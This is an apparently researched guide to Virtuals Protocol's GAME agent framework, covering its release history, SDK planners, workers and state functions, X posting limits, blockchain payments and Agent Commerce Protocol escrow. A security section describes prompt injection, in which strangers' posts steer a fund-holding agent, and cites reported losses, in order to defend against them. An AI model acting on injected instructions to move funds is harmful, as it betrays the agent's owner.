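# The G.A.M.E. framework from Virtuals Protocol: building autonomous agents

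## What GAME is, how it was released and how developers get access

G.A.M.E. (Generative Autonomous Multimodal Entities) is a software framework from the crypto company Virtuals Protocol for building AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary code carries it out. The company originally used GAME to run characters in a video game. By late 2024 it was offering the framework to developers, at first mainly for agents that post on X (formerly Twitter).

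A language model only produces text. A developer who wants it to act has to describe the current situation, list the available actions, extract the model's choice from its reply, run the matching code and feed the result back before asking again. An agent framework is a library that handles this loop so that developers don't have to write it themselves. Virtuals Protocol's *Introducing GAME* calls GAME a "decision-making engine built on foundation models". The developer supplies a goal, a personality, relevant information and a list of available actions, and GAME returns one action to execute. For an agent on X, the list might contain "wait", "reply" and "like". If GAME returns "reply", the developer's code posts the reply.

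Virtuals Protocol runs a large token business alongside its software. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a token is a unit on that ledger that people can hold, send and trade without a bank. According to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026), the company grew out of an earlier project, PathDAO, took its present name in the last quarter of 2023 and moved into AI agents for gaming and entertainment. Its original blockchain is Base, which the crypto exchange Coinbase started.

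An agent token is a token that a creator launches alongside an agent. During the boom of late 2024, the crypto research firm Four Pillars wrote that the platform issued one billion tokens for each new agent and paired them with VIRTUAL, the company's own token, to create a market. Four Pillars called the holders co-owners, with a say in the agent's development and a share in its earnings through buybacks. It added that the treasury functions were not yet running and that most people were using the platform as a launchpad. Coin Bureau later cautioned that a token carries only the rights that its contracts and any legal agreements give it. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, the data service DefiLlama recorded no revenue for token holders. The company earns money from trading, with a 1% fee on each trade for a standard launch. The creator normally gets 70% of the fee and the company's treasury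 gets 30%.

A creator can do all of this without using GAME. Virtuals Protocol's *About Virtuals*, a starter page for builders, tells newcomers to use any framework they prefer and offers GAME as a quick way to begin. So a buyer can't tell from an agent's token what software the agent runs on. Similarly, the figure of more than 18,000 agents that the company announced in February 2026 covers all agents on the platform, whatever software they run on.

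### Project Westworld

GAME's first public demonstration was Project Westworld, a simulation of a Wild West town inside Roblox, an online platform where people play games built by other users. *GAME*, the Virtuals Protocol blog post that announced it, describes a town of ten agents. One of them, the Bandit, is a hidden villain who wants power and chaos. The player has to work out who the Bandit is and persuade the other characters to help capture the villain.

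The company used one character, Ignacio Morales, to explain the planning loop. The developers wrote a character card describing him as a raider with a betrayal in his past, whose goal is to cause as much chaos as possible and rob the rich. At each turn, a task planner receives the card, the state of the game, Ignacio's previous actions and his long-term memory, and produces one broad task. A separate action planner breaks that task into a sequence of small moves that the game can execute, such as storing an item, throwing a knife or unlocking a safe. The game then returns observations, rewards and successes, which the planners use to revise what comes next. The current SDK (software development kit, the library developers use to build GAME agents) still has separate task and action planners.

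Little of this was new, and the company's post cites 13 works. Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023) had already filled a small simulated town with language-model characters that kept memories and made plans. *ReAct* (2022), by Yao and colleagues, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, reading the result of each action before going on. Schick and colleagues' *Toolformer* trained a model to call outside tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The post also cites a robotics paper by Ahn and colleagues, whose method steers a model towards actions the robot can perform. Ignacio's moves must likewise stay within what Roblox allows.

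Virtuals Protocol claimed that autonomous characters gave "more diverse storylines and outcomes" than standard ones, with little repetition between playthroughs, and called the result "an infinitely replayable world". It published no measurements, not even a count of playthroughs, and it neither defined repetition nor reported results from a version of the town with ordinary scripted characters. The post is therefore good evidence that the company built the demonstration, but not that the planners produce variety. Readers could not check for themselves because the playable version was still some weeks away. The post dates from June 2024 at the earliest, and probably not long after, judging by the newest item in its reference list, a newsletter from that month.

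### From the Sandbox to the SDK

The first tool that outside developers could use was the Agent Sandbox, a hosted web interface for setting up and testing an agent. Virtuals Protocol had renamed it GAME Cloud by 12 December 2024, when the company's log of developer sessions lists a question-and-answer on "GAME Cloud (previously known as Sandbox)". On 19 December, the company previewed a Python library for the same hosted service.

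That first library was small and could deploy agents only to X. According to Virtuals Protocol's *Virtuals Python API Library*, a developer wrote a goal, a description of the agent and a description of its world, picked from a list of ready-made X actions, simulated one step, and then deployed the agent. Developers could add custom actions, but each was a single API call (one request to one web service), defined by a web address, a request type, and stock sentences for success and failure.

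The rewrite of 8 January 2025 removed this limit. Virtuals Protocol's *Virtuals Python SDK Library* lists the changes, and the important one is that a function could now be any Python code. One function could fetch data, run calculations on it and post the result, whereas the older library needed a separate call for each request and could not run the calculations. Developers could also now steer the lower planner with a written description, as they already could with the upper planner and the functions. I consider this the real start of GAME as a general framework, since the earlier library was a tool for controlling an X account.

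The company then moved its code to a new repository under the organisation name game-by-virtuals. It posted a notice on the old repository saying that it would no longer maintain that code and that developers should switch to the new one. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, first recorded the new organisation on 9 January 2025, the day after the rewrite. The company also renamed the package from virtuals_sdk, which stopped at version 0.1.6, to game_sdk.

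In May 2025, npm, the registry for JavaScript and TypeScript packages, listed 23 packages from the company and its partners, 16 of which had last changed about two months earlier. Most were plugins, ready-made sets of functions for a single service. DepScope, a service that tracks the health of software packages, dates the last release of the core Python library, 0.1.5, to 26 March 2025, and Socket's *@virtuals-protocol/game* dates the last release of the core TypeScript library, 0.1.14, to 21 April 2025. Work on related packages continued a little longer. The company updated its X client library on 23 May. Another plugin connects GAME agents to the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), the company's system for agents that hire and pay one another, and piwheels' *acp-plugin-gamesdk* lists 16 releases of it between 9 May and 14 July 2025.

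### Choosing a way in

In 2025, developers could use GAME through the web interface, a short script that controlled a hosted X agent, or the full SDK. The more they wanted to customise, the more code they had to write and keep running.

| Route | What the developer did | What the agent could reach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAME Cloud | Configured the agent in a web interface; Virtuals hosted it | X only | Deprecated |
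| Hosted X agent | Set the goal, description and actions in a Python script; Virtuals hosted it | X, with some support for replies on other platforms such as Telegram | Still in the Python instructions, but its key comes from the old Sandbox |
| Full SDK | Wrote functions in Python or TypeScript and ran the program | Any service that the developer's code could reach | The remaining documented route for new work |

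Virtuals Protocol marks GAME Cloud "Deprecated" in its own documentation, meaning that the company no longer recommends it and may switch it off. Hayes (2026), in *Virtuals Protocol’s Three-Layer Stack Aims to Turn AI Agents Into an Economy*, still presented it in July 2026 as the low-code way to deploy an agent, without giving a source. The company's label is authoritative, but the confusion is understandable because the same documentation page still includes an old promise to bring Telegram and Discord to GAME Cloud.

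Virtuals Protocol still describes the hosted X agent in *GAME Python SDK Library*, the instructions for the current package, and tells developers to get the agent's key from the Agent Sandbox. The Sandbox is the old name for GAME Cloud, an interface the company has deprecated, so a new project has little reason to start with the hosted agent.

With the full SDK, the developer writes the functions and runs the program, but the planning is done elsewhere by language models accessed through the company's API. The Python package is 36 kilobytes and depends on three small libraries, one of which sends web requests. The SDK's open-source licence covers the code on the developer's machine but not the planning service. If the company turned that service off, every agent built this way would stop choosing actions.

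Access requires an API key, a password-like string that identifies a program to an online service. In the instructions for its X library, Virtuals Protocol tells developers to open the GAME Console, sign in with a crypto wallet (the software that controls a blockchain account), create a project and generate the key. The wallet is used only to log in. Chat agents, a simpler kind of agent in the TypeScript SDK, need a newer key that begins with "apt-". Virtuals Protocol states that anyone with an API key can use GAME, whether or not an agent token is involved.

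The GAME token is separate from the framework. It is a crypto token that launched on Base on 23 September 2024 and had a total market value of about $3.6 million in late October 2026, according to CoinDesk's *GAME by Virtuals*. Developers do not need the token to use the framework, and an agent that runs on the framework need not be connected to the token.

After getting a key, the developer installs the package or copies the code from the repository. Copying the code takes slightly longer but is the better option, because the company last changed the Python repository on 1 October 2025, six months after the last packaged release. Neither option confirms that the planning service still works, so it is sensible to run one of the bundled examples before writing new code.

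### How actively the company maintains GAME

GAME looks dormant, though the company has not withdrawn it. In early December 2026 the Python package was still at version 0.1.5, which was more than 20 months old. When DepScope checked the repository around the start of May 2026, it found 31 open issues and no changes for seven months. It scored the package 34 out of 100 for health and advised caution, but recorded no known security holes. It also counted 47 downloads a week, very few for a framework from a platform with thousands of agents. That count excludes TypeScript users and anyone who copied the code directly, so it doesn't measure how many GAME agents are running.

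The documented models are also old. Virtuals Protocol's instructions list Meta's Llama-3.1-405B as the default, with Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B as alternatives. All five first came out between July 2024 and January 2025, so a developer starting in late 2026 would be using models around two years old unless the service accepts others that the company has not documented.

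Meanwhile, the company has shifted its focus to payments and commerce. Its main product for developers is now EconomyOS, which gives an agent a wallet, a payment card, an email address and a way to buy computing power. ACP handles paid work between agents, and an assistant called Butler lets people find and hire them. Tiger Research's *Virtuals Protocol* also describes a robotics business that owns 31 humanoid robots and collects data for training them.

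Outside accounts still treat GAME as central to this range. QuickNode's *Virtuals Protocol* names it as one of three core components, and Hayes puts it at the base of a three-layer stack, with ACP above it and EconomyOS on top. The upper layers can be used without GAME, however. Coin Bureau lists GAME among the current products but points out that a builder can keep an existing framework and connect it to Virtuals only for the economic functions.

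The company's recent teaching material fits Coin Bureau's account better. Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide* divides the system into identity, capital, commerce and compute, and GAME is not one of the four. The pitch for its 2026 workshop, *Using Agents for Autonomous Internet Payments via EconomyOS*, opens with "Your agent can reason" and offers to teach the agent to pay and earn. Developers are expected to have already built the reasoning part, in GAME or in something else. Even for Butler, the company chose a model that is not on GAME's published list. According to Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol*, the company tested several models and chose Google's Gemini 3 Flash, mainly because most of the others hit rate limits that made the chat unreliable.

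## Building an agent: goals, workers, functions, state and memory

A GAME agent consists of a high-level planner, one or more low-level planners, and a set of functions. The high-level planner turns the agent's goal into tasks. A low-level planner turns one task into a sequence of function calls. In the SDK, the developer sets up the high-level planner through an object called the agent, and each low-level planner through a worker. The functions contain the code for actions such as posting a message or fetching a price.

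The Python code from Virtuals Protocol's January 2025 rewrite shows how these parts fit together. The current package's instructions still describe these parts, though later releases may have fixed some faults in the January code.

### Writing the parts

The developer starts with a goal and a description. The description covers the agent's personality and the world it operates in, which older versions kept in separate fields.

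Each function has a name, a description, a list of arguments, an optional hint and the code to run. The SDK sends everything except the code to the planner, so the model has to choose an action from its written description. The developer can give each argument a type, but this is only a label for the model, and the SDK doesn't enforce it. If a function needs a valid address or a number below some limit, its own code has to check for that. Long ID numbers need extra care because language models sometimes miscopy them.

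In Python, a function returns a status, a message and a dictionary called `info`. The SDK sends the status and message to the planner but leaves out `info`, so developers can use it to pass data to their own code.

The developer then groups the functions into workers. Each worker has a description and an optional instruction. According to a comment in the source, only the high-level planner uses the description, to decide which tasks to give the worker. The low-level planner doesn't receive it, so a rule such as "reply only in English" belongs in the instruction, which the SDK copies into the worker's state.

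| What the developer supplies | Planner that uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal | High-level | Creating tasks |
| Agent description | Both | Setting the personality and the world |
| Worker description | High-level | Choosing a worker for each task |
| Worker instruction | Low-level | Adding rules for carrying out tasks |
| Function names, descriptions, arguments and hints | Low-level | Choosing a function and filling in its arguments |
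| Agent state | High-level | Showing the agent's overall situation |
| Worker state | Low-level | Showing the worker's surroundings |

The developer writes the state functions last, one for the agent and one for each worker. In Python, the SDK passes each function the latest function result and the current state, and the function returns the new state. The usual name, `get_state`, doesn't show that the function also updates the state. In January 2025 the developer dylanburkey, in *Feature/sdk improvements*, proposed documentation in which one of these functions counted requests, and a reviewer suggested renaming it to make the updating clear. In Virtuals Protocol's TypeScript examples, the state functions take no arguments, so the developer's code has to record any changes somewhere else for them to read.

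In the Python SDK, a worker that runs correctly on its own can fail inside an agent. Many state functions create their starting data when the current state is empty, as the company's instructions recommend. But inside an agent, the SDK starts each worker with the agent's state, so the current state isn't empty and the worker never creates its own data. A counter like dylanburkey's would then crash unless the agent's state happened to contain the same count.

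Before running the agent, the developer has to register it. Creating the agent object sends its name, goal and description to Virtuals' servers, which return an ID. Calling `compile` then sends each worker's ID and description. (The TypeScript version uses `init` to set up the agent.) If the developer adds a worker later, it won't be available to the high-level planner until they compile again.

### One step of the loop

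Once the agent is running, the Python SDK repeats the same cycle:

1. It exchanges the API key for an access token, then sends a second request describing the situation. This contains the agent's state, the current worker's state and functions, and the status and message from the last function.
2. Virtuals' servers return the current task, plans from both planners with written reasoning, and an action. The action can be to call a function, continue a function, switch to another worker or wait.
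3. If the action is to call or continue a function, the SDK finds the function by name, runs it on the developer's machine and saves the result. It then updates the current worker's state.
4. The SDK updates the agent's state and starts again. The next request includes the saved result, so the planners can react to it.

If a function crashes, the SDK catches the error, marks the call as failed and sends the error text to the planner, which can then try something else. The SDK doesn't catch errors in its own requests to Virtuals' servers, so one failed request stops the whole program. It also sets no time limit on these requests, so the program can hang if a server doesn't respond. A proposal by dylanburkey would add retries, but it was still open when last recorded. Developers should run the agent under a tool that restarts it after a crash until they have checked how the current version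 behaves.

Switching workers takes a step in which no function runs. The SDK still holds the last function's result, so it passes that result to the servers and the agent's state function again. If the developer counts purchases in the state function, it could count a single purchase twice. Counting inside the function that makes the purchase is safer.

### The Chaos example

The SDK comes with an example agent called Chaos, whose goal is to conquer the world by causing chaos. Its state lists five objects: an apple, a banana, an orange, a chair and a table. It has two workers, one for throwing fruit and one for throwing furniture. Both workers have functions for taking an object and sitting on one, and each has its own throwing function. The example also defines a function for throwing any object, but neither worker has it.

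In this illustrative trace, the replies from the servers are invented, but the rest follows the code. The fruit thrower comes first in the list, so it is the starting worker. The first request contains the five objects and the fruit thrower's three functions. The high-level planner creates the task "start a food fight", and the low-level planner chooses to throw the apple. The SDK runs the function, which checks that an apple is a fruit and returns "Successfully threw the apple across the room!" The state function then returns the same five objects, so the next request contains both the success message and a list that still includes the apple.

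The planner could now throw the apple again, and the function would report another success. Virtuals Protocol notes in the file that the state is fixed only to keep the example simple, but a real agent built this way would have the same problem. For example, a trading agent's state would still include money it had already spent.

The example has several other faults:

- **Missing status:** The throwing functions return a status called `ERROR` when the object is unsuitable, but the library defines only `DONE` and `FAILED`. If the fruit thrower tries to throw the chair, Python raises an error, which the SDK catches and reports as a failure. The planner gets Python's error text instead of the intended explanation that a chair is not a fruit.
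- **Contradictory labels:** The state labels the table as something to sit on, but the sitting function rejects it.
- **Imaginary objects:** The function for taking objects accepts any name, so the agent can "take" a spaceship. It can also throw a mango, although there isn't one in the room.
- **Wrong advice:** A comment in the file tells developers that the agent and its workers can share one state function. If they use the example's worker function for both, the program crashes at once, because that function expects a result and the agent starts without one.

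Sharing a state function also doesn't make the workers share a state. The SDK stores a separate state for each worker and updates only the one that has just acted. Even if the fruit thrower removed the apple from its own list, the furniture thrower would still see it. The simplest solution is to keep a single record of the room outside the workers:

```python
room = {"apple", "banana", "orange", "chair", "table"}
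fruit = {"apple", "banana", "orange"}

def throw_fruit(object, **kwargs):
    if object not in room & fruit:
        return FunctionResultStatus.FAILED, f"No fruit called {object} here", {}
    room.remove(object)
    return FunctionResultStatus.DONE, f"Threw the {object}", {}

def get_state(result, state):
    return {"objects": sorted(room)}
```

The function now rejects fruit that isn't there, removes what it throws and uses a status that exists. The agent and both workers can use `get_state` because it ignores its arguments and reads the shared record. In a real agent, the record would be a database or a fresh reading from the outside service, such as a wallet's current balance.

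### What the developer can and cannot inspect

Developers can read and change the open-source SDK, but the planners run on Virtuals' servers. Developers therefore can't see the instructions the model receives, how much of an agent's history those instructions include, or what causes the service to replace a plan.

The servers return the planners' written reasoning, which helps with debugging. For example, a developer can see from it that the high-level planner misunderstood a worker's description. But a language model also generates this reasoning, so it may not reflect how the model reached its choice. To find out whether a change helped, a developer has to run the agent several times and compare what it did.

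Virtuals' servers receive everything in the agent's state, the current worker's state and the messages that functions return, so developers should keep passwords, wallet keys and customers' personal details out of all three. Storing such data in `info` keeps it off those servers only if the state functions don't copy it into the state.

People outside the project can see even less. The functions are ordinary code, so a developer could run one by hand, and the resulting post or payment would look the same as one the planner had chosen. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) could see the transactions of four crypto projects with public blockchain addresses, but couldn't establish whether software had made those transactions without human help.

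### Memory

Virtuals Protocol has described a more capable memory than its SDK offers. It wrote that the long-term memory in its Roblox town let agents recall past events and conversations. The article *Virtuals Protocol* on the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki similarly describes agents that remember each interaction across different platforms and a "Long Term Memory Processor" that retrieves past experiences and reflections.

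The January 2025 SDK has no function for saving, searching or deleting memories. It gives the developer the current state and a session, which consists of the last function result and a random ID. The SDK never sends the session ID to the servers, so developers can't use it to resume earlier work.

The SDK doesn't send the previous plan back with each request, so the servers must store any plan that lasts more than one step, at least for a while. But the SDK registers a new agent every time the program starts and has no option for supplying an old agent's ID, so I assume an agent loses all its memory when its program restarts. With the hosted X agent, however, the developer chooses a session ID and can use it again to continue the earlier session.

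With the full SDK, the developer has to store anything that must survive a restart, including conversations, users' preferences, the posts the agent has answered and the payments it has made. The record of payments matters most, because without it the agent could send the same payment twice.

The state functions should then load only the relevant parts of this record, because the SDK sends the full state with every request and a model can process only a limited amount of text. An ordinary database is enough for most agents. MoltBrain, an outside service, sells a plugin that lets GAME agents search memories from earlier sessions by meaning. It charges one cent per paid request in USDC, a crypto token designed to stay worth one dollar. An agent that searched its memory once a minute would spend $14.40 a day.

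### Continuous agents, single steps and workers

A continuous agent suits an open-ended goal, such as running an X account. After the developer calls `run`, the high-level planner keeps creating tasks until someone stops the program. The TypeScript version lets the developer set a pause between steps, and the company's example uses 60 seconds. The January Python version starts each step as soon as the last one finishes, and its "wait" action only prints a message before the next request. A Python developer who wants the agent to act once a minute has to write the timer.

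Calling `step` runs the loop once. This is useful when another program controls the timing, for example by running a step whenever new data arrives. The Python SDK runs the chosen function before `step` returns, so the developer can only approve the action from inside the function.

A worker can also run alone to answer a single request. In one of the TypeScript examples, Virtuals Protocol gives a worker a Telegram message asking for a picture of a cat hugging an AI. The worker calls functions until the servers return "wait", which ends the task. It has no high-level planner, so it won't generate further tasks. For simple conversations, Socket lists a simpler option in the TypeScript package called the chat agent. It needs only a description and the user's messages, and it can also call functions.

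The January Python worker has three practical faults. "Wait" can mean either that the worker finished the task or that the task was impossible, so the developer has to check the results to find out which. If the servers return "wait" before any function has run, the program crashes. If the developer gives the same worker a second task, the first request for the new task still includes the last result from the old one. Calling `get_worker` for each task avoids this because it creates a new worker every time.

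For most projects I would start with a worker. It is easier to test because the developer chooses the task and can compare the outcome with what they wanted. Virtuals Protocol similarly described its earlier library's low-level planner as "sufficient for many applications" on its own. The high-level planner is worth adding only if the agent has to find its own tasks.

### Choosing a model

A developer creating an agent or a worker can choose any of the five models listed on Virtuals Protocol's package page. The default is Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the oldest of the five.

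The page has no test results or advice on which model to use. A developer can compare models by giving each one the same tasks and counting how often it picks the wrong function or fills in an argument incorrectly. The tasks should include any long IDs the agent will have to copy, since models differ in how reliably they copy them.

A function can run any code, so it could call a newer model to write a post or analyse a document, then return the output to GAME. The older model would still choose when to call that function and what to do with the result.

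## Letting the agent post on social media and make transactions

A GAME agent can post or pay only through functions that the developer writes or installs. An agent for X usually needs one worker with three functions, which search for posts, reply to them and publish new ones.

Virtuals Protocol's *Twitter Plugin for GAME SDK* handles the connection to X for Python developers. An early version included a ready-made `post_tweet` function. Version 0.2.10 instead provides an X client, and the developer writes a short function around its `create_tweet` method.

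### Credentials and limits on X

The plugin accepts either four keys from a project the developer creates with X or an access token from an Enterprise plan that Virtuals Protocol sponsors. To get the token, the developer runs a command with a GAME API key and signs in to X. The token is free and allows 35 calls every five minutes.

This choice became much more important in 2026. X introduced pay-per-use access on 6 February and restricted automated replies on 23 February to reduce spam from language models, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its changelog. A pay-per-use account can now reply only if the original author has mentioned it or quoted one of its posts. According to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026), the rule also covers the older Free, Basic and Pro plans. Enterprise customers are exempt.

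Pay-per-use customers also can't quote posts through the API, and they can include only one cashtag (a token or stock symbol such as $VIRTUAL) in each post. According to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), X intends this access for hobbyists and early-stage products and expects commercial users to buy Enterprise access.

The sponsored plan would therefore be valuable if it still works, but neither the plugin's instructions nor X's rules confirm that it does. A developer can find out by requesting a token and publishing a test post. To test the exemption, the developer also needs to have the agent reply to a post from a second account that hasn't mentioned the agent.

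| Limit or price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original posts from an unverified account | 50 a day |
| Replies from an unverified account | 200 a day |
| API requests to post, per user | 100 or 200 every 15 minutes |
| API posts and reposts together, per user | 300 every three hours |
| Calls with the sponsored token | 35 every five minutes |
| Price of a post on pay-per-use | $0.015, or $0.20 with a link |
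| Price of a permitted reply on pay-per-use | $0.01 |

X cut the daily limit for accounts without a paid subscription from 2,400 posts to 50 in May 2026, according to heise online's *X*. X's page about posting gives a limit of 200 requests per 15 minutes, but Czuryszkiewicz (2026) found a limit of 100 in X's table of limits on 7 May. An agent that exceeds an API limit gets error 429 and has to wait.

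### The sample X bot

Virtuals Protocol includes a small X bot in the instructions for its TypeScript SDK. The bot's goal is to search for tweets and reply to them, and one worker holds its three functions. The bot takes one step every 60 seconds, or at most 1,440 steps a day.

An unverified account would reach its daily limit in 50 minutes if every step published an original post, or in three hours and 20 minutes if every step sent a reply. The bot might have to pause sooner, because X divides the daily allowance into half-hourly portions. The bot wouldn't reach the API limits, since one call per step is only 15 calls in 15 minutes and 180 in three hours. For an account with a higher daily limit, the main constraint would be cost. Publishing 1,440 posts a day costs $21.60 on pay-per-use, or $288 if they all contain links.

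The sample also sets `tweet_limit: 15` in the worker's state. The planner can read this value, but no code counts the posts or enforces the limit.

Even if the developer finished this bot, X would reject most of its replies to posts it found by searching if it used pay-per-use access, because the people who wrote those posts hadn't mentioned it. The developer would need Enterprise access or a different goal for the bot, such as answering people who mention it.

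As published, the bot never contacts X. Each function has a "TODO" comment where the request should go. The search function returns the same two invented tweets for every query. The posting function writes "Posting tweet" to the log, then returns the status `Done` and the message "Tweet posted". The log and the planner therefore both receive a report of a post that doesn't exist, and the planner may plan a follow-up.

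The simplest way to catch this is to look at the account. The program can also check X's response. According to X's *Create or Edit Post*, a successful request returns the code 201 with the new post's ID and text. A function should report success only if it has received that ID. In Python, it could look like this:

```python
def post_tweet(tweet, **kwargs):
    if posts_today() >= 15:
        return FunctionResultStatus.FAILED, "Daily limit reached", {}
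    response = client.create_tweet(text=tweet)
    post_id = (response.data or {}).get("id")
    if not post_id:
        return FunctionResultStatus.FAILED, "X returned no post ID", {}
    save_post(post_id)
    return FunctionResultStatus.DONE, f"Published post {post_id}", {}
```

Here `client` is the plugin's X client, and `posts_today` and `save_post` are the developer's own functions for reading and updating a database. The code now enforces the limit of 15. If a request times out, X may already have published the post. The SDK would still report a failure and the planner might post again, so the developer should check the account's recent posts before allowing another attempt.

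Developers can test most of this without publishing anything by using X's API Playground, which simulates the API on their own machine. Eval Engine's *Virtuals G.A.M.E NodeJS Implementation* describes an outside plugin that scores the quality of each reply and uses the score to decide whether to post it.

### How a model's choice becomes a transaction

A developer can delete a bad post but usually can't cancel a blockchain payment. A wallet has a public address for receiving funds and a private signing key, a secret number that authorises spending, so anyone who has the key controls the funds. A transaction is a signed instruction to the blockchain, such as to send tokens to an address or to call a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain that can hold and move funds. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts signing keys with ordinary API keys, which a service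 can restrict or revoke.

Suppose the planner decides to swap 10 USDC for ETH, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain:

1. The planner returns the name of the swap function and its arguments: the two tokens and the amount.
2. The function, running on the developer's machine, looks up the contract addresses and converts the amount into the token's smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places, so 10 USDC becomes 10,000,000.
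3. The function builds the transaction, signs it with the key and sends it to the network.
4. The function waits for the network to confirm the result and reports it to the planner.

The model never needs access to the key. But even when it makes a sensible choice, the agent can lose money if the code gets the second step wrong. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this risk with mistakes in unit conversion. The last step can go wrong in the same way as the sample X bot. Sending a transaction produces an ID immediately, but the transaction can still fail, so the function shouldn't report success until the network confirms the transaction.

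A plugin can package these steps for many services. Enso, a company that makes tools for building transactions, says its GAME plugin gives agents access to more than 200 onchain services. In its example, a user swaps ETH for USDC, deposits the USDC with the lending service Aave, borrows other tokens against the deposit and invests them. Enso says it bundles all four actions into one transaction with "no extra approvals, no manual steps".

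Bundling helps because a transaction either completes or fails as a whole, so the agent can't end up with the deposit but not the loan. However, neither the planner nor a person can check the swap before the agent borrows money. If the investment then loses value, the agent still owes the loan.

Enso's other claims need more caution. It promises "always the best path, lowest cost" but gives no comparison with other services. It advertises both "one-click execution", which suggests that a person approves the transaction, and execution "on autopilot", which suggests that nobody does. A person approves the transaction only if the developer's function waits for approval before signing. Enso also calls GAME agents "AI-driven smart contracts", but they are ordinary programs that call smart contracts.

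### One job on the Agent Commerce Protocol

ACP lets one agent hire another without either having to trust the other to pay or deliver. Both agents must first register, and the seller lists a service and a price. Virtuals Protocol's *ACP Plugin* then gives a GAME agent the functions for each stage. If a buyer wants a market report for $1, the job runs like this:

1. **Request:** The buyer's agent searches for sellers and calls `initiateJob`.
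2. **Negotiation:** The seller's agent accepts or rejects the job with `respondJob`.
3. **Payment:** The buyer's agent calls `payJob`, and a smart contract holds the $1 in escrow.
4. **Delivery:** The seller's agent sends the report with `deliverJob`.
5. **Evaluation:** An evaluator, who may be the buyer, accepts or rejects the report. The contract then pays the seller or refunds the buyer.

Descriptions of the ACP job process vary. Virtuals Protocol's *ACP Fund Transfer v2 Integration Flows Use Cases* describes evaluation as optional. In Print Money Lab's *How the ACP Job Lifecycle Works* (2026), a developer who hit errors at every phase wrote that starting a job locked $0.01.

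*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that Virtuals staff helped write, sets out escrow rules. After delivery, only the evaluator can release the payment or reject the work. If the deadline passes first, anyone can trigger a full refund to the buyer. This prevents money from getting stuck, but a seller who did good work goes unpaid if the evaluator never responds. The draft also allows the buyer to be the evaluator, so a dishonest buyer could keep the report, reject it and get the $1 back.

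The GAME plugin sets the deadline to one day by default. Its sample evaluation code accepts every delivery, so a developer who copies it will pay for whatever the seller delivers. Virtuals Protocol also warns that the buyer may not receive everything the seller delivered, because evaluation is incomplete in the plugin's first version.

Some evaluators are language models. Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol drives the economic contribution of autonomous AI agents* describes how Gemini 3 Flash helps decide whether a job is complete by comparing the request, the agreed terms and the delivered work. Google Cloud doesn't report how often the model is wrong. Mao and colleagues warn that a compromised evaluator could approve fraudulent work or reject honest work, and that a seller could bribe an evaluator or secretly control one.

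To connect an agent, the developer adds a ready-made worker from the plugin, a block of text for the agent's description, and a state function that lists current jobs and deliverables. This list grows over time, so the plugin has settings for keeping only the most recent items. The published example of the state function uses `await` but isn't declared `async`, so it won't run until the developer fixes it.

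piwheels dates the first Python version of the plugin to 2 April 2025. The TypeScript plugin relies on a separate ACP library, which developers can also use without GAME.

### Protecting an agent that holds funds

An agent that reads posts, job requests or blockchain data takes in text from strangers. Language models can't reliably distinguish this text from the developer's instructions, so a stranger's message can change what the agent does. Researchers call this prompt injection, and it is especially serious when the agent can spend money. Virtuals' own assistant, Butler, faces this risk. Google Cloud describes users tagging it under a post on X and asking it to trade based on a chart in the post.

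Attackers can also bypass the model. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, report that an agent called AIxbt sent $100,000 worth of ETH to an attacker. They call this a command injection attack, but AIxbt's maintainer said in March 2025 that the attacker had broken into the agent's control dashboard and queued the commands there. Agents can also lose money without an attacker. Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. It ran on a different framework, OpenClaw, and neither loss is evidence of a fault in GAME. Issuers of some tokens can freeze stolen funds, but a developer can't count on getting money back.

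The three papers recommend overlapping protections. Mao and colleagues emphasise spending limits, checks on each action and keeping the model separate from the signing key. Algithami adds simulating transactions before signing and human oversight, while Marino and Juels call for testing before release and for emergency stops. GAME leaves most of this work to the developer:

| Protection | What GAME supplies | What the developer has to add |
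|---|---|---|
| Keeping the key from the model | Functions run on the developer's machine, so the planner doesn't need the key | Keep the key out of states, messages and logs |
| Spending limits | None in the documented SDK; in ACP, escrow limits each payment to the agreed price | Limits per payment and per day across all functions |
| Checks before signing | None; the SDK doesn't even enforce argument types | Lists of allowed recipients and tokens, and a simulation of each transaction |
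| Human approval | No approval step | A pause inside the function for large or unusual payments |
| Separating untrusted text | No marking of text from strangers | Filters, labels and a separate program for payments |
| Records and emergency stops | A logger and the planner's written reasoning | Secure records, alerts and a way to block further signing |

Payment functions are still exposed to untrusted text even when they have their own worker. The January 2025 Python SDK resends the last function's message after switching workers, so posts from a search could be in the planner's input when it chooses a payment. A safer design uses one program to read strangers' text and another to make payments, and passes only a few checked values between them, such as an amount and a recipient from an approved list.

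Mao and colleagues list the "GAME framework" as Virtuals' protection for agent integrity, which means keeping an agent's decisions from being corrupted. The SDK doesn't justify that description, because dividing planning between two models doesn't stop either from following a stranger's instructions. The limits on the planner are more useful. It can choose only from the developer's functions and can't change their code. If the payment function refuses to send more than $20 a day, and no other function can sign transactions, a malicious post can't make the agent exceed that limit.

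## Choosing a framework: what projects did with GAME and how the alternatives differ

Developers choosing a framework usually look for products that already run on it. Products that run on GAME are hard to identify because people often label an agent "Virtuals" when it has a token on the Virtuals platform, which accepts agents built with any framework.

Code that imports the SDK (`game_sdk` in Python or `@virtuals-protocol/game` in TypeScript) and requests the next action from Virtuals' servers is strong evidence that a project uses GAME. A log of the planner's replies would be stronger, since published code can differ from what a developer runs. A developer's own statement also counts if it describes a running agent. Plugin use is weaker evidence, because a program can use Virtuals' X client or ACP library without calling the planner. A token, an ACP listing or a wallet with many transactions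 is not evidence that a project uses GAME.

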